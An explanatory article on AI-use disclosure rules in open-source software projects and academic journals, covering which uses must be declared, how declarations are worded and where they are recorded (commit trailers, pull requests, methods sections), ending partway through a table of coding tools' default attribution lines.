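# Disclosure requirements for AI-assisted authorship in software and scholarly work

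## What disclosure rules are and who has adopted them

An AI disclosure rule requires people who submit work to state whether they used generative AI to make it, and sometimes how. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The rules mostly concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the writing and coding tools built on them. Academic journals and conferences have such rules, as do open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. Journals first adopted them in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most leading journals had a rule by late 2025. In 2026, most popular open-source projects still had no written AI policy of any kind.

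### How code and manuscripts reach acceptance

Much open-source work passes through GitHub, a site that hosts code. A contributor changes a separate copy of the project and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that change into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process: reviewers comment line by line, automated tests run, the contributor revises, and a maintainer, someone with the authority to do so, merges the change. Maintainers are often unpaid. The discussion stays on the pull request's page, and the change enters the project's permanent history as one or more commits, each with a message from its author. Contributors can end the message with labelled lines called commit trailers. They add the trailer "Signed-off-by:" to affirm the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

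Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, do the same job by email. A developer posts a patch (a proposed change) to a mailing list, other developers criticise it, and the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel accepts or rejects it. Only Linus Torvalds, who started the project, can merge patches into the main version, but he selects few of them himself. In one release he selected 112 of more than 9,500, according to the Linux kernel's *How the development process works*. For the rest he trusts his maintainers, who trust the maintainers below them. Most of these people also have day jobs. In the busiest weeks of a release cycle, the project merges close to 1,000 changes a day.

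Journals review manuscripts privately, and the public sees only the published article. An editor can reject a manuscript outright or ask outside experts for advice, which the editor is free to ignore. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reviewers must keep the manuscript confidential and should destroy their copies afterwards. If the journal publishes the paper, it should keep the original submission, the reviews and the correspondence for at least three years. If it rejects the paper, best practice is to delete the manuscript. An author can therefore disclose AI use to the editor alone, in the cover letter, or to all readers, in the paper itself. Contributors rarely have that choice on an open pull request, because the public can read it.

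### Four positions on AI

An organisation that accepts outside work can ban AI, permit it without asking for a declaration, permit it only if contributors declare it, or have no stated rule. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) collects examples from software. The maintainers of PostgREST, a database tool, forbid any content created with AI assistance. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, tell contributors that they need not mention AI because it is "a normal developer's tool", like a code editor or a keyboard. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to declare all AI use, name the tool and state how much it assisted the work.

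In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) divided the policies that 5,114 journals had in January 2025 along the same lines.

| Position | What an honest contributor who used AI does | Software example | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Withholds the work | PostgREST | 27 |
| Permission without disclosure | Submits it as usual | ClickHouse | 2 |
| Disclosure rule | Submits it with a declaration | Ghostty | 3,556 |
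| No stated rule | Guesses | Most popular projects | 1,529 |

Classifying policies takes some judgement. He and Bu found journals that described their policy as "open" or "liberal" but made disclosure compulsory in a specific clause, and they counted those as disclosure rules. Software bans often have exceptions, commonly for documentation and translations. Many disclosure rules apply only above an undefined threshold, such as "significant" or "substantial" use.

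### Why supporters want disclosure

Software maintainers mostly justify disclosure rules on the grounds that a declaration helps reviewers decide what to look at and how closely. "We just want transparency so reviewers know what to look for," write the maintainers of OpenClaw, an AI agent project, in a policy that Hora and Robbes quote. PyTorch's maintainers, who encourage the use of AI, warn that current LLMs without proper guidance easily produce changes that look correct but contain major flaws. A reviewer who takes polish as a sign of care will misjudge such a change. The argument for disclosure holds only if reviewers read declared work differently and the people who declare include those whose work needs the extra reading.

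Journals put more weight on responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises editors, holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". In the declaration used by Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, authors name the tool and its purpose, then confirm that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for the article (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). Under COPE's position, authors are just as responsible if they declare nothing, so the declaration affirms a duty they already have.

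One argument for disclosure is that it helps maintainers trace problems discovered long after a change was merged. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts more than 300 open-source projects, recommends adding a line such as "Generated-by:" to the commit message, with the tool's name and version, so that software could later gather these lines into a provenance file. Its *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* gives the example of a contributor who discovers that a tool's output reproduced code under an incompatible licence and must notify the foundation. With labelled commits, maintainers could look up what else came from that tool. They could do the same if a tool were found to produce a particular security flaw repeatedly.

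Disclosure also tells readers how the work was made, which matters more to journals than to most software projects. Zhang defends Elsevier's rule by arguing that readers, editors and reviewers need to know which parts of an article AI significantly shaped. If AI was used in the research itself, for instance to analyse data, Elsevier asks for a reproducible account in the Methods section, much as it would for any other instrument.

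A single disclosure statement will rarely do all of this. A reviewer will see a remark in a pull request's description, but someone searching the commit history five years later may not. A note to a journal's editor does not inform the article's readers.

### The first rules

The journal rules began after a few authors listed ChatGPT as a co-author. In the last week of January 2023, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and nearly 3,000 journals, announced that a chatbot could not be an author. Elsevier took a similar position. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* reported that both publishers still let authors use the tool if they disclosed how. Springer Nature wanted the disclosure in the methods or acknowledgements section.

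*Science* went much further. According to Sankaran (2023), in *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*, its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, barred all text, figures and images produced by AI tools and warned that a violation could count as scientific misconduct on a par with plagiarism. He exempted data sets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI for a study. Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, compared policies across academic publishing and found no other that forbade AI-generated text.

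*Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, criticized publishers for a "knee jerk reaction" to a handful of cases, some of them apparently experiments to test the limits of authorship, while the tool's many other uses went unexamined. This criticism is a little unfair to rules that already asked for disclosure of ordinary use, but it helps explain why journal policies so often pair the duty to disclose with a statement that AI cannot be an author.

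Professional bodies soon made it standard to bar AI authors and require disclosure of AI use. COPE's position, from 13 February 2023, is that AI tools cannot be authors and that authors should state which tool they used, and how, in the Methods or a similar section. EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) records that ICMJE added AI guidance to its recommendations that May. Journals were now to require authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript, as American Nurse told its contributors.

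*Science* lifted its ban on 16 November 2023, less than ten months after announcing it. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) lists the new terms: authors had to disclose AI use in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and give the full prompt, the tool and its version in the methods section. AI-generated images remained banned unless the editors gave permission. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained that they had started out very restrictive while they waited to learn which uses scientists would consider permissible. They also pointed to changes at ICMJE and other bodies; by then the field had settled on disclosure. They did not suggest that the ban had failed in practice.

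Editors have since kept revising the details. In January, ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that reviewers, editors and publishers, as well as authors, should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. In *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, the *American Journal of Political Science* editors Reiter and Berinsky (2026) required authors to disclose any AI tool they had used in the research or the manuscript. Four months later, AJPS (2026) announced another revision, noting that the technology and the norms around it were changing quickly.

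Open-source projects took up disclosure for different reasons. In *ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors*, Shaposhnik, Apache's head of legal affairs, named intellectual property as the pressing concern and reminded contributors that they may give away only what they own or have the right to share. Apache recommended its "Generated-by:" line but did not require it. An unofficial later draft, Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, still describes the line as a convention.

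Other projects banned AI-assisted contributions. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by a software-industry analyst firm, dates the first open-source policies to 2023 and places the early bans among low-level system projects, where reviewers' time is scarcest. Its examples are the Linux distribution Gentoo, the operating system NetBSD and the machine emulator QEMU. Bans have since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and game projects such as OpenTTD.

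### How common the rules are now

Hora and Robbes studied the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), excluding copies of other projects and any repository with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "generative AI", read the 158 sets of guidelines that contained one, and discarded 45 false hits. They also looked for dedicated AI policy files. In total, they found 118 projects with a policy. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. Disclosure is required by 51%, and 74% require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the AI's output and takes responsibility for it.

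The percentages cover only projects that have an AI policy. Of all 1,000 repositories, 60 (6%) have what Hora and Robbes count as a disclosure requirement, and their search found no AI policy for 882. The true number of policies is probably somewhat higher, because the search followed a link to outside documentation only when it was the only such link in the guidelines.

"Require" is also too strong a word for some of the 60. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, is in this group, but its maintainers only "encourage disclosure" and add that they do not use it to police anyone's tools. Several others only request it. The 22% includes both Mastodon, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and PostgREST, which prohibits them. Only four policies state that disclosure is unnecessary, which leaves 54 that do not address the question. At most 26 of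 those 54 discourage AI, so at least 28 projects allow it without mentioning disclosure.

RedMonk's survey covers 86 organisations, including large foundations, and found 72 formal policies. These figures don't show how common policies are, because the survey's compiler went looking for policies, starting with 32 organisations and adding projects that readers said were missing. The survey is better evidence of what the policies contain. Most permit AI with conditions, and most are more concerned with code quality and the burden on reviewers than with copyright. Projects that want disclosure have not agreed on a label for it. The Linux kernel, which is in the survey, adopted a disclosure rule in early 2026 and moved to drop it that October.

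Disclosure rules are far more common in publishing than in software. He and Bu found an AI policy at 70% of their 5,114 journals in January 2025, nearly always a disclosure rule. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%. The study covered only journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking. One LLM classified the policies, a second checked the results, and He and Bu settled disagreements by hand. According to MIT Communication Lab's guide to journal policies (2023, updated November 2026), most publishers allow AI use if it is disclosed. However, He and Bu found a declaration of AI use in only about 0.1% of the papers they searched.

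Disclosure rules are more common at journals than in software projects, partly because of who writes them. Springer Nature and Elsevier together publish more than 5,000 journals, and a single decision at either company can change the instructions for thousands of them, while an open-source project usually has to write its own rules.

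## Which uses of AI have to be declared

Disclosure rules vary widely in their thresholds, meaning the amount or kind of AI use that triggers a declaration. A contributor may have to declare the same use to one project but not to another. Some rules cover any use, while others cover only "substantial" use or list the tasks that count. Some publishers exempt spelling and grammar checks.

### Any use at all

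Biome, a tool that formats and checks web code, has one of the broadest disclosure rules in software. Its *Contributing* guide requires contributors to disclose "any kind of AI assistance" and how much they used, even if the AI wrote none of the code. One of the guide's sample disclosures is for someone who asked ChatGPT to explain the codebase and then wrote the whole solution by hand.

Medical journals that follow ICMJE have a similar starting point. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* covers AI-assisted technologies used "in the production of submitted work" and sets no minimum level of use.

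If contributors must declare any use of AI, they don't have to judge whether they used it a lot. But reviewers then receive many declarations they have no use for, because many code editors now offer to complete lines of code with AI. The maintainers of Zed, a code editor, addressed this in *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs*, which requires disclosure of any AI assistance, with "a small exception" for trivial tab-completion.

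### "Substantial", "significant" and "meaningful" use

Other projects set the threshold with an adjective or adverb. Hugo, which builds websites from text files, requires disclosure if "a substantial part of your contribution is autogenerated with AI". The Docusaurus project, which makes a documentation tool, asks whether "a significant portion of your code" is AI-generated. The Julia programming language project asks about "substantial contributions from a generative AI tool", and the Oh My Zsh project, which makes add-ons for the command line, asks contributors to mention AI tools they used "meaningfully". AsyncAPI's *AI usage policy* uses the phrase "materially AI-assisted".

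Hora and Robbes rightly criticise such words as vague. The rules also cover different things. Docusaurus's rule is about code, so it would not require anyone to declare an AI-written manual page. Hugo's covers the whole contribution. Oh My Zsh's could cover a long conversation with a chatbot even if none of the chatbot's text ended up in the contribution.

Measuring the generated share of a contribution is also odd if the aim is to help reviewers. A reviewer has the same 200 generated lines to check whether they make up all of a 200-line patch or a tenth of a 2,000-line one.

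Bioconductor, a collection of software for biology, has a more usable rule. Its *AI policy and Third Party Code* covers any "non-trivial portion" of a contribution that was copied from somewhere else, and counts AI output as copied. Programmers already have some sense of when to credit code taken from another project, and they can apply it here. Code that a person writes by hand after taking a chatbot's advice isn't copied, so the rule doesn't cover it.

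### Named tasks and line counts

Some maintainers list which uses of AI must be declared. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, lets contributors complete single lines with AI without declaring it. They may also paste in chatbot snippets of under 40 lines if they declare them. The policy forbids code written by an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a whole task by itself.

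Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in the programming language Rust, has an unusually detailed rule. It exempts single-line completions, debugging, exploration, spell-checking and grammar-checking. Contributors should treat a completion with more than one semicolon (a semicolon usually ends a statement in Rust) as LLM code and disclose it. The rule also covers generated test files and code that a person wrote by hand from a plan or architecture that an LLM proposed.

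Naming tasks makes a rule clearer, but projects disagree about which tasks require disclosure. Community Health Toolkit's *AI guidelines* require disclosure of help with debugging, which Linebender exempts. Joomla, a system for managing websites, requires a label on pull requests with AI-assisted code, tests, documentation or "substantial comments", so contributors must still judge which comments are substantial.

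According to Hora and Robbes, PicoClaw's maintainers require every pull request, even one made without AI, to declare one of three levels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The third level covers contributors to whom AI "provided suggestions or none at all". Contributors therefore don't have to decide whether an AI suggestion requires disclosure, but reviewers can't tell from the third level whether the contributor used AI at all.

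### Editing exemptions in publishing

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, exempts "basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation", as well as assistive technology for disabled people if authors use it solely for accessibility. Authors must declare AI use that substantively changes sentence structure or the organisation of a passage. They must also declare AI translation and any references that an AI tool selected or edited, but not ordinary use of a reference manager. They should declare the use of AI on code shown in the manuscript even if it only tidied the formatting.

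It is hard to decide whether ordinary editing has to be declared, because a tool that repairs an ungrammatical sentence will often restructure it. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford reports that Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundaries.

Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Springer Nature told authors they need not declare "AI assisted copy editing", which the publisher defined as improving the readability of text written by people. Springer Nature's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that authors should declare such editing.

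*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI uses into green, amber and red "according to risk level, not by tool type". Polishing language with an LLM is green, and the policy only recommends disclosing it, because disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". "Extensive copy editing" is amber and must be disclosed. The policy can therefore be read as either recommending or requiring disclosure when an author has had a manuscript polished, so declaring it is the safe choice.

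ACM, the main professional society for computing, has instead narrowed its disclosure rule. ACM (2023) required authors to disclose AI-created content in full, exempted spelling, grammar and translation tools, and promised to update the policy as the line between those tools and generative AI blurred. The rule in force by June 2026, quoted in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* from the computing-education conference SIGCSE TS, requires authors to describe AI use in the research itself "in detail in the methods section", including study design, coding, data analysis and figures, but not help with writing. ACM now has to distinguish writing from research rather than editing from drafting, and an LLM that drafts the interpretation of a result is arguably doing both writing and research.

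IEEE, a professional body for engineers, requires authors to state in the acknowledgements which AI system they used, how they used it and which sections it affected.

Conferences mention editing both in rules on which AI uses authors must disclose and in separate rules on which uses are allowed. ACL (2023), a large conference on language technology, compared AI polishing of an author's own text to a spell checker and required no disclosure. According to the blog post *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, announced that position papers in 2026 must be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar peripheral changes.

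### The STM classification

STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, has published a classification of the ways authors use AI to prepare manuscripts. Such a scheme gives journals common names for kinds of use, so that each journal can specify which it allows freely, allows with disclosure, or forbids.

STM has left that second step open. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps academics publish in English, praised the classification but said it was still unclear how publishers should convey it to authors, which uses each journal allows with and without disclosure, and whether the categories can be kept current as the tools change. He also listed questions that most journal guidelines don't answer, such as whether an author has to report using AI to find literature for the introduction, whether Google Scholar Labs counts if ordinary Google Scholar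 doesn't, and what happens if the entire research question was the AI's idea.

Springer Nature's colour categories suggest that even a completed scheme would leave some uses hard to classify. The publisher rates "comparing methodological options" green and "suggesting analytical, experimental or methodological approaches" amber. An author who asks an LLM to compare two methods and gets back a recommendation for a third has moved from green to amber within a single answer.

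### Whether any line can be drawn

Programmers have used automatic formatters, code generators and compilers for decades without declaring them, and some see no principled way to decide which tools should now be declared. Kernel developers discussed this in July 2025, when Gilbert (2025) proposed adding a "Generated-by:" line to any patch if an automated system had produced "a substantial part" of it. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that developers were always adding automatically formatted code, documentation and unit tests (small programs that check the code) without such a label.

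Sasha Levin illustrated the problem with Clippy, a checker for Rust code that prints a warning with a corrected line beneath it and can apply the correction on request. Levin asked whether the programmer should then credit Clippy with writing code. The steps are smaller still with AI completion, and Levin also asked where anyone would draw the line between finishing a variable name and writing an entire function from a comment.

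*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, whose author is a general co-chair of the RecSys 2027 conference, extends the objection to research. A spreadsheet may fill in missing values with AI, a plotting tool may choose the chart and a reference manager may extract the metadata, all without the researcher knowing. Once AI is in everything, the post argues, a statement that AI was used is as informative as a statement that software was used. (The post ends by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it.)

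The historical part of the objection is only partly right. In the same kernel discussion, Kees Cook pointed out that developers had an unwritten rule of describing complex tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites C code according to patterns. The kernel's guidelines for academic researchers already included a written request for such details. Roughly, developers were expected to mention tools that produced some of their work, such as a program that had rewritten the code, but not tools that only processed it, such as a compiler.

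One reply, which builds on that practice, is that disclosure should depend on whether the tool made choices that the contributor did not. A formatter changes the spacing of code whose behaviour a person has already decided. An LLM told to write a function that retries a failed connection may set how often to retry, how long to wait and what happens when every attempt fails. The reviewer can't assume that anyone thought about those choices. Gilbert suggested much the same test during the discussion, based on how much a tool was "originating", whether it was an LLM or an old-fashioned program. Steven Rostedt suggested asking whether the contributor would credit another developer for the same help. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* has a version for authors, which distinguishes between systems that create content from a prompt and tools that act on existing text.

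Levin answered with a single line of code that GitHub Copilot, an AI completion tool, had finished from a comment and the first few words. Gilbert couldn't say whether the tool had originated anything, and wrote, "Heck, I don't know either!" The test fails on cases like this, but very little depends on them, because a rule can exempt short completions, as Linebender's does, and accept that the cut-off is arbitrary. Laurent Pinchart raised a harder problem. The copyright position of conventional code generators is quite clear, but that of LLMs is less so, so the kind of tool can matter legally even if it originated little.

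The other reply is to ask contributors which tasks they used AI for, rather than which tools they used. A researcher can say that a model generated the data without knowing whether the spell checker contains a neural network. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* comes close to accepting this. It would still require researchers to report synthetic data, and perhaps automatically selected parameters, because these affect how readers interpret or reproduce a result, but not boilerplate code that someone had tested and reviewed. This is also a threshold, and a sensible one, though no threshold can cover AI use that the contributor doesn't know about.

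Projects that describe AI as a tool disagree about whether contributors must disclose using it. ClickHouse's maintainers call AI a tool and ask for no disclosure. *AI usage* (2026), a policy file on Google's Chromium code server, describes AI as "merely" an advanced code editor but requires contributors to disclose "any and all" use of it.

### Seven levels of assistance

A year after that exchange, with a disclosure rule in force, kernel developers were still unsure what it covered. On 2 July 2026, Burkov (2026), replying to a proposal to remove the rule, asked which of these would call for an "Assisted-by:" trailer:

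1. An LLM writes the patch from a single request.
2. An LLM writes the patch and the developer carefully reviews every line.
3. The developer explores possible designs with an LLM, then writes the patch by hand.
4. An LLM helps to debug or reproduce a problem, and the developer, having understood it, writes the fix.
5. An LLM reviews a patch that the developer wrote.
6. The developer uses an LLM to research some existing code while writing a patch.
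7. The developer learns something from the AI overview at the top of a Google search.

Burkov had been adding the trailer at levels 1 and 2. He left it out at levels 3 to 5 because adding it there would label practically every patch "LLM-assisted", and the label would no longer distinguish one patch from another. He hoped most people would agree that levels 6 and 7 needed no trailer. He offered to change his practice if he had misread the rule.

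His cut-off is easy to apply because it depends on who wrote the code. It is weakest at level 3, where the LLM may have supplied the most important decision in the patch. If the test is who made the choices, a design taken from an LLM deserves a declaration more than code an LLM typed to a developer's exact specification. Linebender requires a declaration if the code follows the LLM's plan. Hugo's wording, like Burkov's practice, stops at level 2. Biome's wording reaches level 6 and, read literally, level 7.

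### One patch and one paper

Suppose a programmer submits a 300-line patch and keeps a record of the five ways she used AI. Her editor completed single lines of code. An LLM translated her pull request description from Portuguese, drafted a paragraph of documentation, generated 100 lines of tests, and outlined the design, which she then coded herself.

A researcher keeps the same kind of record for a paper. His word processor used AI to complete sentences. An LLM translated a section he had written in Portuguese, drafted a paragraph of the introduction, generated tests for his analysis code and suggested an extra experiment, which he ran.

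The table applies two rules to the patch and two to the paper.

| Use of AI | Patch: Hugo | Patch: Linebender | Paper: Elsevier | Paper: ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | No | No | Probably | No |
| Translation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafted paragraph | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generated tests | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in Methods | Yes, in Methods |
| Suggested idea | No | Yes | Yes, in Methods | Yes, in Methods |

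Under Hugo's rule, the programmer must disclose her use of AI only if the tests, which make up a third of the patch, count as "a substantial part". She must then also state the extent to which she used AI, which could mean declaring some of her other uses.

One passage of Linebender's policy says that translating one's own words usually needs no disclosure, while another allows translated pull-request descriptions "with disclosure". The table follows the second passage because it deals specifically with descriptions.

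Elsevier's policy doesn't mention sentence completion. It exempts spelling and grammar checkers but covers tools whose output may become part of the published text, so it probably covers sentence completion too. The researcher would then have to declare all five uses to an Elsevier journal but only two to ACM, which doesn't require him to declare translation, drafting or autocomplete. ACM's rule therefore allows an LLM to draft an entire paper without any declaration.

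## What a declaration says and where it is kept

Depending on the project, a contributor who has to declare AI use may have to do anything from ticking a box to supplying her prompts. Projects also differ on where the declaration goes. Fedora, a Linux distribution, recommends putting it in a commit trailer, but Kubernetes, which manages software running across many servers, forbids this.

### From yes or no to the prompts

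A disclosure rule can require only a yes-or-no answer. MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, added such a question to its pull request template in February 2026. According to *MicroPython Now Requires AI Disclosure on Every Pull Request* (2026), contributors state either that they used no generative AI or that they did and a human has checked the code. Everyone has to answer, so reviewers can tell a "no" from a forgotten declaration. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) includes a one-sentence disclosure that contributors can paste into the pull request.

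Projects differ in how specifically a declaration must identify the AI used. DebOps, a collection of scripts for managing servers, requires only the word "LLM" and leaves the model's name optional. The Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which hosts software for film production, requires both the tool and the model so that it can track how contributors use AI and base later decisions on the data.

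Fedora accepts either a generic description of the tool or a specific name. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) gives the examples "generic LLM chatbot" and "ChatGPTv5", and one contributor asked whether to copy the first word for word. In the Fedora discussion *Bad example?*, the person who had added the examples explained that the first was deliberately vague because tools have no standard names, naming one might be advertising, and Fedora had no use for the detail. Others wanted a proper record of the model in case a court ruling or a vendor's terms later made it matter. Although nobody can verify the name a contributor gives, as one participant pointed out, a maintainer who learns that one model has been reproducing licensed code can't tell from "generic LLM chatbot" which contributions used it.

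Knowing what the AI did is usually more useful to a reviewer than knowing which model did it. *Changeset 62049* (desrosj, 2026) added a sample disclosure to the WordPress pull request template, with a line for what the AI was used for. An unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation also covers the extent of AI use, with a note that separates the parts an AI drafted from the parts a person wrote.

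The OpenInfra Foundation's *AI policy*, last revised in September 2026, covers the OpenStack cloud software. It asks contributors to state how much of a change came from the AI tool and to include any prompts or background that reviewers need. Prompts can show whether the contributor or the model made a particular choice. A full transcript would show this too, but it would also include dead ends, and few reviewers would read enough of it to find the relevant part.

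The ASWF and OpenInfra examples below are invented to fit the rules, and the Apache one is a paraphrase.

| What the contributor declares | Example | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | I did not use Generative AI tools | MicroPython |
| Yes, in a sentence | This PR was written in part with the assistance of generative AI | Kubernetes |
| AI, no tool named | Generated-By: LLM | DebOps |
| Tool and model | Assisted-by: Cursor / GPT-5 | ASWF |
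| Task | Used for: Initial code skeleton and test suggestions | WordPress |
| Extent | The AI drafted the connection logic; I wrote the error handling | Apache (draft) |
| Prompt | Prompt: "Write a function that retries a failed connection" | OpenInfra |

### How Git stores a trailer

Git is the program that most projects use to record changes. Suppose the programmer with the 300-line patch declares her AI use in the commit message:

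```
Retry failed connections

Try up to five times, doubling the wait each time.
An LLM outlined the design and generated the tests.

Assisted-by: Cursor / GPT-5
Signed-off-by: Ana Souza <email address>
```

1. She types the trailers as the last paragraph of the message, after a blank line, or has Git add them with its `--trailer` option. The `-s` option adds the Signed-off-by line.
2. Git saves the message with the change and computes an identifier for the commit from its contents, including the message and the identifier of the commit before it.
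3. A maintainer merges the commit. If nobody rewrites the message, the trailer is now in every up-to-date copy of the project.
4. Years later, anyone with a copy can run `git log -i --grep="^Assisted-by:"` to list the labelled commits. To investigate a single line of code, they can run `git blame`, which finds the commit that last changed it, and read that commit's message.

A wrong trailer is hard to remove after step 3, because editing the message changes the identifier of that commit and of every later one. The trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it covers both the 100 lines of generated tests and the 200 other lines unless the programmer commits the tests separately.

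Searches also depend on contributors using the labels consistently. The sample commit messages in Apache's draft put "Generated-by:" above the explanation. A text search finds it there, but Git's trailer commands don't, because they read only the end of the message. The draft's sample for heavily edited AI code has a sentence instead of a label. Searching for labels can also overcount AI use. OpenDev's *Comply with Policy for AI Generated Content* added "Generated-By:" to the output of some ordinary OpenStack update scripts, while conceding that most people wouldn't call the scripts AI.

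### Assisted-by, Co-authored-by and Generated-by

The label "Generated-by:" fits a patch that an LLM wrote from a single request, but it overstates the tool's part if a person then rewrote most of the code. It was the only label in the Apache Software Foundation's June 2023 guidance, but the foundation's August 2026 text also accepts "Co-authored-by:".

Programmers normally use "Co-authored-by:" to credit another person. GitHub, where the convention began, displays the co-author beside the author. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, another unofficial draft, suggests that a project can use the line for an AI as a "provenance record" rather than a legal claim, since an AI can't legally be an author. But a reader who sees the line in a commit history can't tell which one the contributor meant. When someone proposed the line for Fedora, another participant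 replied that Fedora's policy makes the human contributor the author in every case.

"Assisted-by:" avoids that problem, and recent policies tend to prefer it. OpenInfra now recommends it, though it still allows "Generated-By:". Trusted Firmware, which makes low-level security software for Arm processors, suggested "Co-developed-by:" in January 2026 but by July had switched to "Assisted-by:" in the Linux kernel's format. The label's weakness is that it covers anything from an autocompleted variable name to an entire generated patch.

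Projects that agree on the label still differ on what follows the colon. ASWF asks for a tool and a model, while the examples from Ansible, a tool for automating server administration, include "Opus 4.6" and "locally trained model". A search across projects can therefore find the declarations but can't reliably sort them by model. Some Apache contributors have proposed another label, "ai-assisted-by:", which makes clear that the assistant wasn't a person. KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, accepts any of the three established labels.

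### In the commit or in the pull request

Cosgrove (2026), in *Updates to the AI usage policy*, announced that Kubernetes contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request description and nowhere else. An AI can't sign the project's contributor licence agreement, so it can't be a co-author, and the steering committee feared that companies would use "Assisted-by:" lines for marketing. Autoware, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, also bans AI trailers and asks contributors to state in their own words which tool they used and how much they used it.

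Reviewers usually read the pull request description first, and it has room for an explanation. But the hosting site stores it outside Git, so a copy of the code doesn't include it. A programmer who wants to know how a line of Kubernetes code came about has to trace the commit back to its pull request on GitHub, which works as long as the project's pull requests stay online.

Trailers can also disappear, because maintainers often squash a pull request's commits into one and may write a new message for it. OpenInfra also tells reviewers to consider removing the label if people substantially reworked the change during review. That credits people fairly, but a fragment of copied code could survive the rework and would then be harder to trace.

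Fedora's rule is to disclose AI use wherever authorship normally appears. For work outside Git, that can mean a document's preamble, a design file's metadata or a category on a wiki page. One participant in the Fedora discussion thought the Kubernetes approach wouldn't work for Fedora, because not all of its work goes through pull requests.

Most projects can ask for both a sentence in the pull request description, for reviewers, and a commit trailer, for anyone who investigates later. Writing both would take a contributor about a minute.

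### Where a paper's declaration goes

Authors have the same two audiences, reviewers and later readers, but journals control what each sees. For the writing, the researcher who kept a record of his AI use might state, "I used ChatGPT to translate one section from Portuguese and draft a paragraph of the introduction, and I checked the result." In the methods section he might add, "An LLM suggested the second experiment and generated tests for the analysis code."

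If a journal's submission form asks about AI use, every author has to answer, as with MicroPython's question. Answers on the form and disclosures in a cover letter both go to the editors, and reviewers and readers learn of them only if the journal passes them on.

Readers of the published paper can see a declaration in the methods or the acknowledgements, but reviewers may not see one in the acknowledgements. Journals that hide authors' names from reviewers often remove that section, because thanks to a colleague or a funder can identify the author.

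*Science* asks for the full prompt in the methods section, which is practical for one prompt but not for a month of conversation. The rest can go in a supplementary log, a separate file with the dates, prompts and outputs. Hardly anyone will read it, but it is useful if someone later disputes what the model contributed.

| Place | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request description | Reviewers and, on a public project, anyone | From submission, on the hosting site |
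| Commit trailer | Reviewers and anyone with a copy of the code | From submission, and in the history after merging |
| Submission form or cover letter | Editors, and reviewers if the journal shares it | During review |
| Methods | Editors and reviewers, then readers | From submission, then publication |
| Acknowledgements | Editors, sometimes reviewers, then readers | From submission, then publication |
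| Supplementary log | Editors, reviewers if they receive it, readers if the journal publishes it | From submission, then publication |

Papers have no widely used equivalent of the trailer. Authors phrase their statements as they like, so anyone counting them has to search the full text for likely wording.

### Lines that coding tools add themselves

Some coding tools add a declaration by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends the commits it makes with a "Co-Authored-By:" line. Anthropic's *Settings reference* says that the line names the model in use at the time. The tool also adds a sentence to pull request descriptions and, for work done in a cloud session, a link to that session. OpenAI's agent, Codex, adds a co-author line only if the user has enabled a commit feature, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*.

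The table gives the most recent documented behaviour of five tools, all from 2026. The options for Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, come from its *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*. The Cursor entries come from staff replies in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*.

| Tool | Default mark on a commit | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Co-author line naming the model | Yes |
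| Codex | None unless the user enables the feature | Yes |
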